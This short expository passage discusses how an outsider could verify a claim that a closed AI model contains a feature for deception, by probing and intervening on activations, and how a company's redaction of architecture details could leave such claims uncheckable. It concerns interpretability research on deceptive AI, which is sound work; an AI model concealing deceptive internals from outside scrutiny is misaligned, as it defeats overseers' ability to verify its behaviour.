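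To check a claim that a closed model has a feature for deception, an outsider would need to run new sentences through the model, read the activations and intervene on them. They would also need to publish enough for others to judge the result. A circuit is hard to describe without some details of the architecture, which Anthropic may redact. If a company removes the evidence that distinguishes two explanations, the outsider may know which one is right, but readers can't check it.
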